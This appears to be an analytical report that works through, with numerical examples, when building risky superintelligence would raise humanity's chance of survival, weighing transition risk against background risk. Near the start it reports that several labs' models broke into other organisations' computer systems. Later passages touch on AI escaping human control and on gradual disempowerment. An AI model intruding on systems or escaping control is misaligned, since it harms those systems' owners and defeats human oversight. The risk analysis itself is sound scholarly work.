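# When Better Survival Prospects Can Justify Developing Risky Advanced AI

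## The survival condition and the terms it uses

Several companies are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) that outperforms people at nearly every kind of intellectual work. People hope for benefits that include cures for most diseases, and fear harms that include human extinction. Those who take both seriously sometimes conclude that a developer may build powerful AI only if doing so credibly raises the chance of survival above what it would otherwise be, and only while safety work keeps pace. This report calls that rule the "survival condition". Parts of the rule appear, usually one at a time, in company statements and philosophical papers.

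The question became practical in 2026. Between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In September OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, delayed the initial training of its next model from November to January, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Both companies intend to keep building. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), a position paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, however, gives human extinction as the expected outcome of building superintelligence (AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities) with anything like present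 methods. In September researchers at Anthropic warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*.

### Two clauses and a burden of proof

The comparative clause sets two probabilities side by side. With $S$ for survival, it requires

$$P(S \mid \text{AI is developed}) > P(S \mid \text{baseline}).$$

The baseline is the alternative to which we compare developing AI, such as never building it, building it later, or a rival building it. Whether something counts as a gain can depend on the baseline. For example, a 2% pay rise is a gain compared with last year's wage but a loss compared with 4% inflation.

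The inequality puts no cap on the risk. If humanity had only a 70% chance of surviving on the baseline, a project with a 25% chance of destroying humanity would pass, provided that success removed the other dangers. If the baseline chance were 99.9%, a project with a 1% chance of catastrophe would fail. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) instead sets an absolute standard, on which the benefits could justify the risk only if it were negligible, for instance under 0.001% per century. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, thinks we have to compare two dangerous paths, since a world without superintelligence has existential dangers of its own and 170,000 people die in it every day. He seems right that following an absolute cap would be odd when the alternative is worse, though a cap has the practical advantage that nobody has to estimate the alternative.

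The pace clause requires safety work to keep up with capability, meaning what the systems can do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supports a version of this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he wants developers to slow the growth of capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". Neglecting safety work also lowers the chance of survival, which the comparative clause already takes into account. The pace clause is still needed because a developer estimates that chance at one moment and then goes on changing its systems for years. Under the pace clause, the permission lapses if the estimate goes out of date.

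The word "credibly" adds the requirement that someone be able to show the gain. A developer that correctly believes its project improves humanity's odds still fails the condition if it can't support that belief. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, similarly propose that progress past each capability threshold "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place", in a statement of 30 November that Anews covered in *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). A developer's assurance alone would not meet that requirement. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the right choices can make the risks very small, but the blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that he asserts this more than he argues for it.

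It is less obvious what would count as showing it. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, told Andy Fitch in a conversation about Ord's book *The Precipice* that we might want a thousand trials to pin down a one-in-a-hundred chance by experiment, and we can't run even one trial of an existential catastrophe. The probabilities have to rest on the best available evidence and a good deal of inference. Since the risk can't be measured by experiment, a workable reading of "credibly" is that outsiders can inspect the evidence and the reasoning and find both sound. As Mathur describes Amodei's proposals for legislation, such outsiders would be government agencies or licensed third parties that test new models, and regulators could block training they judged too risky.

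Even well-demonstrated safeguards bear on only one side of the inequality. Proof that a company can monitor its model helps us estimate the chance of survival if that company builds, but not the chance if nobody does.

### Rival rules

Three other rules compete with the survival condition. An indefinite ban, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose as a global treaty, forbids development no matter what a developer can show. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis adds up all the gains and losses, so enough wealth or medical progress can outweigh a somewhat lower chance of survival. The third rule is to build as fast as possible. Its supporters see delay as the main harm, either because it postpones a technological utopia or because, in Donald Trump's words as Alberto quotes them in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, "whoever wins AI wins".

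Cost-benefit analysis usually uses expected utility, the average value of an option's outcomes weighted by probability. A raffle ticket with a one-in-ten chance of a £50 prize is worth £5 on average, so it is a bad buy at £6 for anyone who values every pound equally. The survival condition also uses probabilities, but it depends only on the probability of surviving, not on how good the surviving world would be.

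### Catastrophe, risk and the people who count

"Survival" here means that humanity avoids existential catastrophe, which is either human extinction or a permanent loss of nearly all of humanity's prospects. A disaster from which humanity could recover doesn't count. Ord gave Fitch two examples of the second kind of catastrophe, in which people stay alive. In one, a collapse ruins the environment so badly that the survivors remain foragers forever. In the other, which Ord calls a world in chains, a global totalitarian regime forces people to live extremely constrained lives with no prospect of escape.

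The concept of existential catastrophe is still imprecise. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) surveys competing definitions, including loss of potential and loss of expected value. An event that left a magnificent future possible but extremely unlikely would destroy most of the expected value but, in one sense of the word, none of the potential. Anyone applying the survival condition has to decide whether humanity would count as having survived if AI brought about such a state.

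The comparison involves two kinds of risk. Transition risk is the one-off chance of catastrophe from introducing a new technology. Background risk, also called state risk in the literature, is the chance of catastrophe per year that persists while the world stays as it is. In Bostrom's heart disease analogy, the transition risk is the chance of dying during bypass surgery, and the background risk is the small daily chance of a fatal heart attack for a patient who declines the surgery.

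Background risk accumulates the longer we are exposed to it. As the reference entry *State vs. step risk* points out, an asteroid strike by 2030 is more likely than one by 2029. Even a background risk of 0.1% a year comes to about 9.5% over a century, since $1 - 0.999^{100} \approx 0.095$. Transition risk doesn't generally grow with the length of the transition, so there is no presumption for or against postponing it. Similarly, delaying heart surgery makes sense if a better surgeon is on the way and the patient's heart can hold out until then.

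The last pair of terms concerns whose lives count when judging a choice. On the person-affecting view, only the effects on people who exist now matter. On the impersonal view, the effects on people who may come to exist matter too. When a couple is deciding whether to have a child, both views count the effects on the couple and any children they already have, but only the impersonal view also counts the life the new child would lead.

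### Four things the wording leaves open

Two people can accept the survival condition and still disagree about nearly every actual project. They may have different baselines or different groups of people in mind. They may also disagree about what "keeps pace" means, or about whether meeting the condition is enough to justify a project.

A hypothetical example shows how much the baseline matters. Suppose a developer's project carries a 10% transition risk and success would end all other dangers, so humanity's chance of survival is 90%. Suppose also that background risk is 0.05% a year over the coming century.

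| Baseline | Survival on the baseline | Does the project pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds | 95.1% | No |
| The developer builds ten years later, at 6% transition risk | 93.5% | No |
| A careless rival builds now, at 20% transition risk | 80% | Yes |

The project is the same in every row. (The middle figure multiplies the 99.5% chance of getting through ten years of background risk by the 94% chance of a safe transition.) Real disputes also depend on the choice of baseline. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, compares building sooner with building later, and concludes that delaying superintelligence tends to lower total existential risk if the risk from AI is high relative to the sum of the other risks, and tends to raise it if not. Amodei's second essay uses another baseline when it describes the idea behind Anthropic, which is that AI would be less dangerous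 with the company in the field than if nobody had founded it. A company could meet that standard even if the industry as a whole failed the comparative clause badly when compared with a world without powerful AI.

Changing whose survival counts can also reverse the verdict. The table's top row counts humanity's survival, and leaving AI alone is the better choice there. But almost everyone now alive will be dead in a century on that path. Bostrom, who adopts the person-affecting view for his paper, assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and would have about 1,400 if it held their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If $x$ is the chance that AI kills everyone at once, building it now gives more expected years of life than never building it whenever $(1-x) \times 1400 > 40$, which is true for any $x$ below about 97%.

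Advocates of a ban can dispute this without rejecting the person-affecting view. *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, grants that delay would lead to deaths if superintelligence didn't kill "exactly the same people". It argues that sick people today very likely have a better chance if humanity holds back, partly because medical research can continue without superintelligence. The crux here is the value of $x$, because someone who puts it at 99% can apply Bostrom's own test and conclude that superintelligence shouldn't be built.

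"Keeps pace" has at least three readings. It might mean that safety improves as fast as capability, which would let a large existing gap persist. It might mean that safety is adequate at every level of capability developers reach, however fast they get there. Or it might mean that developers do not pass a given level of capability until safety meets a set standard. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes something like this third version in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. As Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* summarises the plan, developers would agree on limits, based partly on how well a model predicts text, and would not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. Amodei talks more about time, and thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if developers used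 it for safety work.

On any of these readings, the pace clause can conflict with the comparative clause. In the careless rival example, humanity's odds of survival are 90% if the developer builds and 80% if the rival does. If the developer's safety work started to slip and its figure fell to 85%, building would still improve humanity's odds, so the developer would meet the comparative clause but fail the pace clause. The rule as worded requires both, so the developer would have to stand aside and accept the 80%. Some people who accept the rule will find that intolerable. Others will suspect that a developer in this position is overrating itself, and will see the pace clause as protection against that.

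Read literally, "only if" rules out projects that fail the condition but leaves those that pass open to other objections. OpenAI used the same form in November 2025. *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI* (Das, 2025) reports its statement that no one should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to robustly align and control them ("align" meaning to make a system act on the intentions or values of the people it serves). This doesn't imply that anyone with that ability may go ahead. In their 2026 statement, Altman and Brockman add that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its own future. That is a further requirement unless loss of control already counts as an existential catastrophe, and a benevolent AI that kept everyone alive and prosperous but powerless would be a hard case.

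On a stronger reading, a project that raises the chance of survival may go ahead whatever else is wrong with it. This is close to maxipok, the rule of maximising the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) offers maxipok as a guide to action for people with utilitarian concerns, because many theories of value give even small reductions in existential risk enormous expected value. The stronger reading doesn't follow from the weaker one. A person can hold both that nobody may gamble with humanity's survival for wealth and that a project which improves the odds of survival is wrong if it proceeds by fraud or without the consent of the people it endangers.

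## Comparing the risk of building with the risk of not building

Even without superintelligence, nuclear war, engineered pandemics and technologies not yet invented each carry some chance of existential catastrophe, and the total risk grows over the years. A safe superintelligence might remove these dangers, for instance by designing vaccines within days. If building superintelligence is less risky than living with these dangers, building it raises humanity's chance of survival.

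This argument works only if background risk is substantial and would persist if nobody built AI. Success also has to remove most of that risk, and the transition risk has to be smaller than the risk removed. Even then, the argument shows only that building AI is better than never building it.

### Now, later or never

Suppose background risk is 0.1% a year, and building AI now carries a 5% transition risk but removes the background risk completely if it succeeds. Humanity's probability of surviving the next 100 years is $0.999^{100} \approx 90.5\%$ if nobody ever builds AI and 95% if someone builds it now. Building now therefore meets the comparative clause when the baseline is never building.

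Now suppose the rate of safety progress is 20%, meaning that each year of safety work cuts the transition risk by a fifth. The risk is then 4% after one year, 3.2% after two and about 0.5% after ten. Someone who waits ten years and then builds has to get through ten years of background risk and a much safer transition:

$$0.999^{10} \times (1 - 0.05 \times 0.8^{10}) \approx 98.5\%.$$

| Choice | Chance of getting through the wait | Chance of a safe transition | Survival over the century |
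|---|---|---|---|
| Never build | 90.5% | (none) | 90.5% |
| Build now | (no wait) | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Wait 10 years | 99.0% | 99.5% | 98.5% |
| Wait 50 years | 95.1% | almost 100% | 95.1% |

Building now is better than never building, but it is still a bad choice because it carries more than three times the risk of catastrophe that waiting ten years does. A developer who cites only the 90.5% figure is comparing the project with never building, the weakest alternative. Waiting fifty years is barely better than building now, because the transition risk is almost gone after twenty years and the next thirty years only add background risk.

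The ten-year wait improves survival only because safety work reduces the transition risk. If that risk stayed at 5%, waiting would lower survival to 94.1%. At a 20% rate of progress, the first year of waiting removes one percentage point of transition risk and adds a tenth of a point of background risk, so safety work could progress much more slowly and waiting would still be worthwhile.

### How dangerous the world is without AI

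Building now and never building are equally safe when the annual background risk $b$ satisfies $(1-b)^{100} = 0.95$, which gives a $b$ of about 0.05%. If the true risk is lower, never building is safer, so the project fails the comparative clause.

The choice of a 100-year horizon also matters. At a risk of 0.1% a year, never building gives a 95.1% chance of survival over 50 years, slightly better than the 95% from building now. Over 200 years, the chance of survival without building falls to 81.9%. The longer the horizon, the better building AI looks, provided that it permanently removes the other dangers.

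In an earlier comparison, McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would reduce that risk by about one percentage point. Using Ord's estimates, he put the combined risk from asteroids, nuclear war, climate change and similar ongoing dangers at 0.003% a year. On those numbers, a year of delay removes about 300 times as much risk as it adds. If those were the only other dangers, never building would give about 99.7% survival over a century, and a project with a 5% transition risk would clearly lower the chance of survival.

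The risk of not building is higher once we include other new technologies. Ord's figures for this century are 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 for unforeseen dangers of human origin and 1 in 50 for other dangers of human origin. McAleese combines these into about 8%, which is close to Ord's 10% for AI. Spread evenly over the century, 8% is roughly 0.08% a year, which is above the break-even. On these estimates, the case for eventually building depends almost entirely on engineered pandemics and on technologies that we can't yet describe.

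McAleese considers the strongest argument for hurrying to be that humanity faces only one dangerous transition if superintelligence comes first, but several and then AI as well if it comes last. Hurrying also leaves less time for alignment research. His rule compares AI risk with the sum of the other risks, so an AI risk of 10% and other risks totaling 8% would be nearly tied. But a decision to delay by a year should depend on how much each risk changes in that year rather than on the totals. By his figures, a year's delay lowers AI risk by one percentage point and raises the other risks by less than a tenth of a point. The exception is when another dangerous technology is due at a particular time, because delaying AI past that date adds all of that technology's risk at once.

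People can also lower background risk without superintelligence. McAleese recommends differential technological development, or slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) similarly suggests that several years of it could be quite valuable if transformative AI might arrive soon. In the worked example, if ordinary progress cut the background risk by 2% a year from its starting value of 0.1%, never building would give a 95.8% chance of survival and would beat building now. An opponent of superintelligence can still favour progress in nearly everything else.

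### Why standing still is unsafe

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, criticise economic research that treats stopping all technological progress as perfectly safe. They argue that if any risky technology already exists, stagnation leaves people exposed to it forever.

An earlier version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), has a simple model of this. The hazard rate $\delta$ is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, and it depends on the level of technology $A$. The chance of avoiding catastrophe forever is

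$$S_\infty = e^{-X}, \qquad X = \int_0^\infty \delta(A_t)\,dt,$$

where $X$ is the cumulative risk. If technology stops advancing, $\delta$ stays at some positive value, $X$ grows without limit and the chance of surviving forever is zero. At 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving a thousand years is only 37%. Going back to safer technology wouldn't help much either. If some disaster returned the world to its condition in 1924, people would have to go through the nuclear standoffs of the past century again.

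The model also gives an argument for speed. If humanity passes through each level of technology once, the total risk is the hazard rate at each level multiplied by the time spent there:

$$X = \int_{A_0}^\infty \delta(A)\,\frac{1}{\dot{A}}\,dA,$$

with $\dot{A}$ for the speed of technological progress. Doubling the speed halves the time at every level, and so halves the total. This is true even if the next few levels are more dangerous than the present one. People living through the acceleration would see the yearly risk rise and might conclude that they had made things worse, when in fact they were getting through the dangerous stretch sooner. If no safe level lies ahead, catastrophe is certain on the current path, and a temporary acceleration can't make it any more likely.

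Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2025 version identifies two ways in which growth lowers risk. It brings forward technological solutions, and it makes people richer, so they become willing to pay more for safety. The second effect would produce an "existential risk Kuznets curve", named after the idea that pollution first rises and then falls as a country gets richer. To model it, the 2024 version has a planner who decides what share $x$ of potential consumption to keep, giving up the rest for safety. The hazard rate is

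$$\delta = \bar{\delta} A^\alpha x^\beta,$$

where $\bar{\delta}$ is a constant, $\alpha$ measures how strongly technology raises the risk and $\beta$ how strongly sacrifices lower it. A poor society values extra consumption highly, so the planner keeps all of it and the risk climbs with technology. In a rich society extra consumption is worth less and people have more to lose by dying, so the planner gives up a growing share.

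Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate this with 2% annual growth and a current hazard rate of 0.1% a year, the same rate as in the worked example. The hazard rate rises for about 25 years and then falls, and humanity's chance of avoiding catastrophe forever is about 65%. Instantly moving all technology forward by ten years would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

That gain is small compared with how much a delay could reduce the risk from AI. Ten years at a standstill, with an annual hazard rate of 0.1%, would reduce humanity's chance of surviving by about 1%. In the worked example, safety researchers use the same ten years to cut the transition risk from 5% to about 0.5%. A person can therefore accept this model and still want to delay superintelligence.

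### When speed adds risk

So far the model includes only the danger of being at a given level of technology. Driving quickly through an area of falling rocks leaves less time for a rock to hit the car, but it also makes a crash more likely. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore let the hazard rate depend on speed as well, multiplying it by $\dot{A}^\zeta$, where the exponent $\zeta$ (zeta) sets how sharply risk rises with the pace of experiments.

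In slides for a January 2025 talk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner give $\zeta = 1$ as the case where speed has no direct effect on total transition risk. Each experiment is then equally dangerous however soon it follows the last, just as a fixed number of rounds of Russian roulette is equally deadly at any pace. Stopping permanently would avoid the risk from the remaining experiments, but running them sooner wouldn't change it. If $\zeta$ is above 1, faster growth raises transition risk because experiments are more dangerous when they happen close together, plausibly because researchers have less time to learn from each one before the next.

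2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes a passage from the December 2025 version. According to that passage, there may be a limit to how fast growth should be if we want to minimise risk, but the safest growth rate is above zero as long as there is any state risk.

To see why, suppose that developing a set of technologies at today's pace carries about 1% background risk and 4% transition risk, with $\zeta = 2$. At half the pace, the background risk doubles to 2% and the transition risk halves to 2%, so the total falls from 5% to 4%. At a quarter of the pace, the background risk is 4% and the transition risk is 1%, so the total is 5% again. The safest pace is therefore half of today's, and a society already moving more slowly than that would lower its total risk by speeding up.

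2PM, a business publication, draws a much stronger lesson: "Risk is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun." This doesn't follow, because the safest speed may be above zero but still well below the current one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that the safest rate "may easily be high", and that richer societies may adopt stricter safety policies in anticipation of faster growth, which can make acceleration safer overall even when $\zeta$ is above 1. But their growth rate describes technology as a whole, so it isn't enough to determine how fast to develop the technology whose transition risk is most disputed.

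### Where the argument for growth fails

The argument needs everything that affects risk to speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which it doesn't. The hazard rate is technology multiplied by a safety factor that shrinks as $(1+t)^{-2}$, so safety improves over time at the same rate however fast technology grows. If technology grows as $(1+t)^{0.5}$, cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of survival is $e^{-2}$, or about 14%. If it grows as $(1+t)^{1.5}$, cumulative risk is infinite and catastrophe is certain. Stagnation would be safer than either, with a 37% chance of survival, because safety would keep improving while technology stood still. AI developers could be in a similar position if money speeds up capability but alignment research mostly needs time.

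The argument also depends on economic conditions. If $\beta$ is no greater than $\alpha$, society can't lower the hazard rate while keeping its standard of living, and changing the speed of growth doesn't affect whether catastrophe eventually happens. Another parameter, $\gamma$, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If $\gamma$ is 1 or less, even the planner's best policy leaves no chance of surviving forever. If it is below 1, acceleration can shorten civilisation's expected lifespan. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite evidence that $\gamma$ is above 1. However, Trammell told Epoch AI, a research organisation, that new goods can reverse the link between wealth and the willingness to give up consumption for safety, because richer people with attractive new things to buy may not feel that they have enough.

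A more practical objection is that no planner governs the world. *Book Review*, an essay on Aschenbrenner's original 2020 paper, reports a criticism from Shulman, who argues that a world that coordinated its safety spending would have invested enough after earlier coronaviruses to stop COVID-19. In such a world, he argues, competition also wouldn't push companies or states to take risks with AI at everyone else's expense. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also says that a lack of coordination could prevent the Kuznets curve. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that sufficiently extreme policy failures can make acceleration harmful, so the objection depends on whether a race between AI companies is a failure of that size.

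Another objection, from the discussion at *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth*, is that rushing through the dangerous period probably stops making sense if the peak in risk is high enough, as it might be with AI. This is mistaken in the version of the model without transition risk, because humanity has to pass the peak eventually and passing it faster is always safer. The objection is a good one if the height of the peak depends on how well people have prepared, as it does in the worked example.

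### Whether risk falls after a "time of perils"

Both the worked example and the hope of surviving forever depend on risk eventually becoming very low. The time of perils hypothesis holds that humanity is passing through a short dangerous period that will be followed by lasting safety. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts it. According to Harris (2023), in *Summary*, Thorstad's paper "High risk, low reward" takes the hypothesis to mean less than 50 centuries of elevated risk, followed by a risk of less than 1% a century.

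One of the three arguments Thorstad examines for the hypothesis is that humanity will become wiser, perhaps by coordinating better or caring more about future generations. He replies that coordination is unlikely to lower risk enough, since some countries already contain 15% of the world's people, and that governments are unlikely to be much more patient than their voters. Another argument is that people will settle other planets, but that would give little protection against bioterrorism or misaligned AI.

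He thinks the Kuznets curve is the best of the three but still finds it unconvincing. In Aschenbrenner's 2020 model, consumption drives the risk, whereas in practice the worst risks plausibly come from technology. More spending on safety also might not work. Technology for deflecting asteroids, for example, could have military uses that increase the danger. And real societies may not behave optimally. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their 2024 model withstands his criticism of the earlier draft. It does address his objection about consumption, since its hazard rate depends directly on technology. But it still assumes that safety spending works and that a planner chooses the best policy, so it doesn't answer his other two objections.

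Thorstad leaves AI out of his analysis. In a footnote, he mentions the argument that AI could end the time of perils by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the risks, but says he doesn't have space to address it. In the comments below Harris's summary, Larks objects that this argument is the main reason most people believe the hypothesis. Another commenter, titotal, thinks it severely unproven that AI would fix everything forever, and calculates the effect of a more modest AI. If each century is worth $v$ and the risk of extinction is 20% a century, the future is worth $4v$ in expectation. An AI that permanently halved the risk would raise that to $9v$, a good result but not an astronomical one. Wei Dai replies that a steady risk of 10% a century is implausible, because a civilisation that had developed nearly every technology it can could build defences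 against all known threats without worrying about new inventions. He puts the chance that some threat has no affordable defence at perhaps 20%.

AI can meet the survival condition without making the world as safe as the time of perils hypothesis requires. In the worked example, building now gives a better chance of surviving a century than never building, as long as successful AI removes at least slightly more than half of the background risk. If a risk of 1% a century remained, building now would still give about a 94% chance of survival. If AI removed exactly half of the background risk, the chance would be 90.4%, slightly below the 90.5% for never building.

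Thorstad's doubt matters more over very long periods. If some constant risk remains forever, the chance of surviving forever is zero with or without AI, so the comparative clause gives no basis for choosing between them. We could instead compare how long humanity can expect to last. At a risk of 0.1% a year, that is about 1,000 years. Building now and halving the risk gives a 95% chance of lasting an expected 2,000 years, which makes the overall expectation about 1,900 years. The same AI therefore narrowly fails the test over a century but easily passes on expected duration. Anyone using the survival condition has to say whether "a better chance of survival" refers to surviving a set period or to expected duration.

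### AI as a source of background risk

AI could also add dangers that persist after a successful launch. Nuclear weapons are a precedent, because humanity survived their invention but has lived with the risk of nuclear war ever since. Gerald Monroe, another commenter on Harris's summary, expects the danger of AI systems escaping human control to recur every century as long as people are much less capable than the systems.

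*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) builds this into an economic model. Using an AI model carries some risk each month, and each advance to a stronger model carries a further risk that depends on the size of the advance. Slowing down spreads the same advances over more months. Unless safety research reduces the risks, this increases the total risk from use and leaves the risk from advances unchanged. A pause stops the risk from new advances while it lasts, but the models already in use still carry risk each month.

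This makes waiting riskier than the worked example suggests, since existing AI would be present throughout a ten-year wait that started today. But waiting is still better than building now as long as the background risk during those ten years stays below about 0.46% a year, which is more than four times the original figure.

AI may also cause harm gradually, without any single dangerous transition. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" hypothesis, in which AI slowly weakens economic and political structures until some event triggers an irreversible collapse. *The Economics of p(doom)* models gradual danger as a yearly extinction risk that rises in proportion to the logarithm of consumption. Each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to the yearly risk, so the risk rises faster if AI speeds up growth.

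Suppose, in the worked example, that AI removes all the old dangers but its own yearly risk climbs steadily from zero to 0.1% over the century. That risk averages 0.05% a year, so building now again gives a 90.4% chance of surviving the century, almost the same as never building. By the end of the century, though, people would face the same yearly risk as before anyone built AI, and the risk would still be rising.

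## Whether survival means people now alive or humanity as a whole

In the worked example, humanity faces a background risk of 0.1% a year, but individual people face a much higher one. Someone with 40 years left on average has about a 2.5% chance of dying in any given year, and is certain to die eventually. A project that would be reckless for humanity can therefore be worth the risk for people now alive, if success would let them live much longer.

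"Survival" in the survival condition could mean that humanity continues or that the people now alive go on living. Under the first meaning, the deaths of everyone now alive don't affect the test as long as other people take their place. Under the second, it makes no difference whether anyone comes after them. Few people hold either view in such an extreme form, but the extremes show how much the answers can differ.

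### Why a 97% risk can raise life expectancy

The 97% cutoff comes from the go/no-go model in Bostrom's 2026 paper, in which a successful launch raises the average remaining life from 40 years to 1,400. He gets the 40 years by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from global life expectancy at birth, roughly 73. The 1,400 years come from the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07% a year. If that rate never rose with age, people would live another $1/0.0007 \approx 1{,}400$ years on average.

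The general version also allows for life getting better. Let $x$ again be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Let $m_0$ be the yearly chance of death without superintelligence and $m_1$ the yearly chance after a successful launch, and let $q_0$ and $q_1$ be positive weights for the quality of life before and after. At a constant death rate $m$, the average remaining life is $1/m$ years. People can therefore expect $q_0/m_0$ quality-adjusted years without a launch and $(1-x)\,q_1/m_1$ with one, and launching is better when

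$$x < 1 - \frac{q_0\,m_1}{q_1\,m_0}.$$

Bostrom works out this risk cutoff for a large gain in lifespan and for a gain of only 20 years, which might happen if ageing turned out to be very hard to stop:

| Quality of life after launch, compared with now | Cutoff if 40 years become 1,400 | Cutoff if 40 years become 60 |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 97.1% | 33.3% |
| Twice as good | 98.6% | 66.7% |
| Ten times as good | 99.7% | 93.3% |

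The figure of 1,400 years is arbitrary, as some readers of the paper complained, but even a lifespan ten times longer would raise the cutoff by less than three percentage points. The 40-year figure is easier to challenge because it is based on the assumption that nothing except superintelligence will greatly extend life. Suppose people now alive have a one-in-five chance of reaching 1,400 years through ordinary medical research. Their life expectancy without superintelligence is then $0.2 \times 1400 + 0.8 \times 40 = 312$ years, and the cutoff falls to 78%. Bostrom agrees that effective anti-ageing therapies could justify a much later launch, but he treats them as a separate scenario.

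The 97% also depends on treating a year of life in the distant future as worth as much as next year. If people discount future years at a rate $\rho$, the average remaining life is worth $1/(m+\rho)$ and the condition becomes

$$x < 1 - \frac{q_0\,(m_1+\rho)}{q_1\,(m_0+\rho)}.$$

At a discount rate of 3% and equal quality of life, the cutoff is only 44%. This is consistent with Bostrom's finding that, with the same discount rate and no prospect of making AI safer, launching is better at a 20% risk and never launching is better at a 50% risk.

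Another assumption is that 1,400 years of life are worth 35 times as much as 40. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately, which suggests that they value extra years less the more they already have. He models this with a curvature parameter of 0.26, which he describes as typical of the health economics literature. On that scale, 1,400 years are worth about 14 times as much as 40, and the cutoff in the go/no-go choice falls only to about 93%. Discounting therefore makes much more difference than ordinary risk aversion.

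Because the model's quality weights are positive, death is the worst outcome it allows. Critics replied that AI could also leave large numbers of people in inescapable servitude. If there were a 10% chance that everyone would get 1,400 years of a life as bad as present life is good, the highest acceptable risk of extinction would fall from 97% to 77%. If those years were ten times as bad, launching would be the wrong choice even with no risk of extinction.

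### Surgery and Russian roulette

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to heart surgery and rejects several other writers' comparison to Russian roulette. He argues that a person who refuses to play Russian roulette walks away unharmed, whereas people who refuse superintelligence will still die of something, most of them within a few decades. He says one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", in reply to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

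Each person is already dying, but humanity as a whole is not. Nearly everyone alive in 1900 has died, and humanity is still here. If humanity is the patient and its background risk is 0.1% a year, it can expect to live another thousand years. An operation with a 5% chance of death might still be worth having, as it was in the worked example, which covered a century, but one with a 90% chance of death would be absurd. The surgery analogy works for both people now alive and humanity, but it supports extreme risks only for people now alive.

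Bostrom leaves the impersonal view to future work. He says that his results don't by themselves support any particular policy, since nobody fully controls when superintelligence arrives and a badly run pause could do more harm than good. In a note at the top of the version he posted online, he adds that choosing the best date overall would also require considering other important factors.

The two versions also differ in how strongly they state a central claim. In the PDF, Bostrom says it is "clear" that our individual life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon. In the posted version, he calls this "plausible". The weaker word seems right, because someone who expects near-certain extinction can accept the whole model and still reject the claim.

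### Wealth and longer lives

Bostrom's high cutoffs come mostly from longer life. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Jones also considers how much risk would be worth taking for wealth. He imagines a planner who adds up the well-being of everyone, including people born later.

In his simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance of ending humanity for each year of use. The planner decides how long to run it. Another year is worthwhile as long as the extra growth is worth more than the lives it puts at risk, so the planner stops when

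$$v(c) = \frac{g}{\delta},$$

where $g$ is the growth rate, $\delta$ is the yearly risk of extinction and $v(c)$ is the value of a year of life, measured in years of average consumption. Jones puts $v(c)$ at about 6 in the United States today, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 there and average consumption is around $40,000. Since $g/\delta$ is 10, the planner runs the AI until people are rich enough for a year of life to be worth ten years of consumption.

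How long that takes depends on $\gamma$, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If $\gamma$ is 1, utility is logarithmic, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. $v(c)$ then rises with the logarithm of consumption, so people must become $e^4 \approx 55$ times richer for it to go from 6 to 10. At 10% growth this takes 40 years, during which the risk of extinction adds up to $1 - e^{-0.4}$, or about a third.

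That result is fragile. If the AI were twice as dangerous, $g/\delta$ would be 5, which is below 6, and the planner wouldn't use it at all. The result also disappears if extra consumption loses its value faster. With $\gamma = 2$, the planner stops once people are only 57% richer, which takes four and a half years and carries a 4% risk. With $\gamma = 3$, the planner stops after less than two and a half years, at a risk of about 2%.

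The low figures are due to a ceiling on well-being. When $\gamma$ is above 1, no amount of consumption can raise a person's well-being past a certain level, and people in rich countries are already fairly close to it. In Jones's second model, where the extinction risk occurs once, when AI is adopted, the cutoff for 10% growth is 4.9% with $\gamma = 2$ and 1.9% with $\gamma = 3$. If AI made consumption infinite overnight, the cutoffs would rise only to 7.1% and 2.6%. With logarithmic utility there is no ceiling, and the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. Jones finds that unappealing, as most people probably would.

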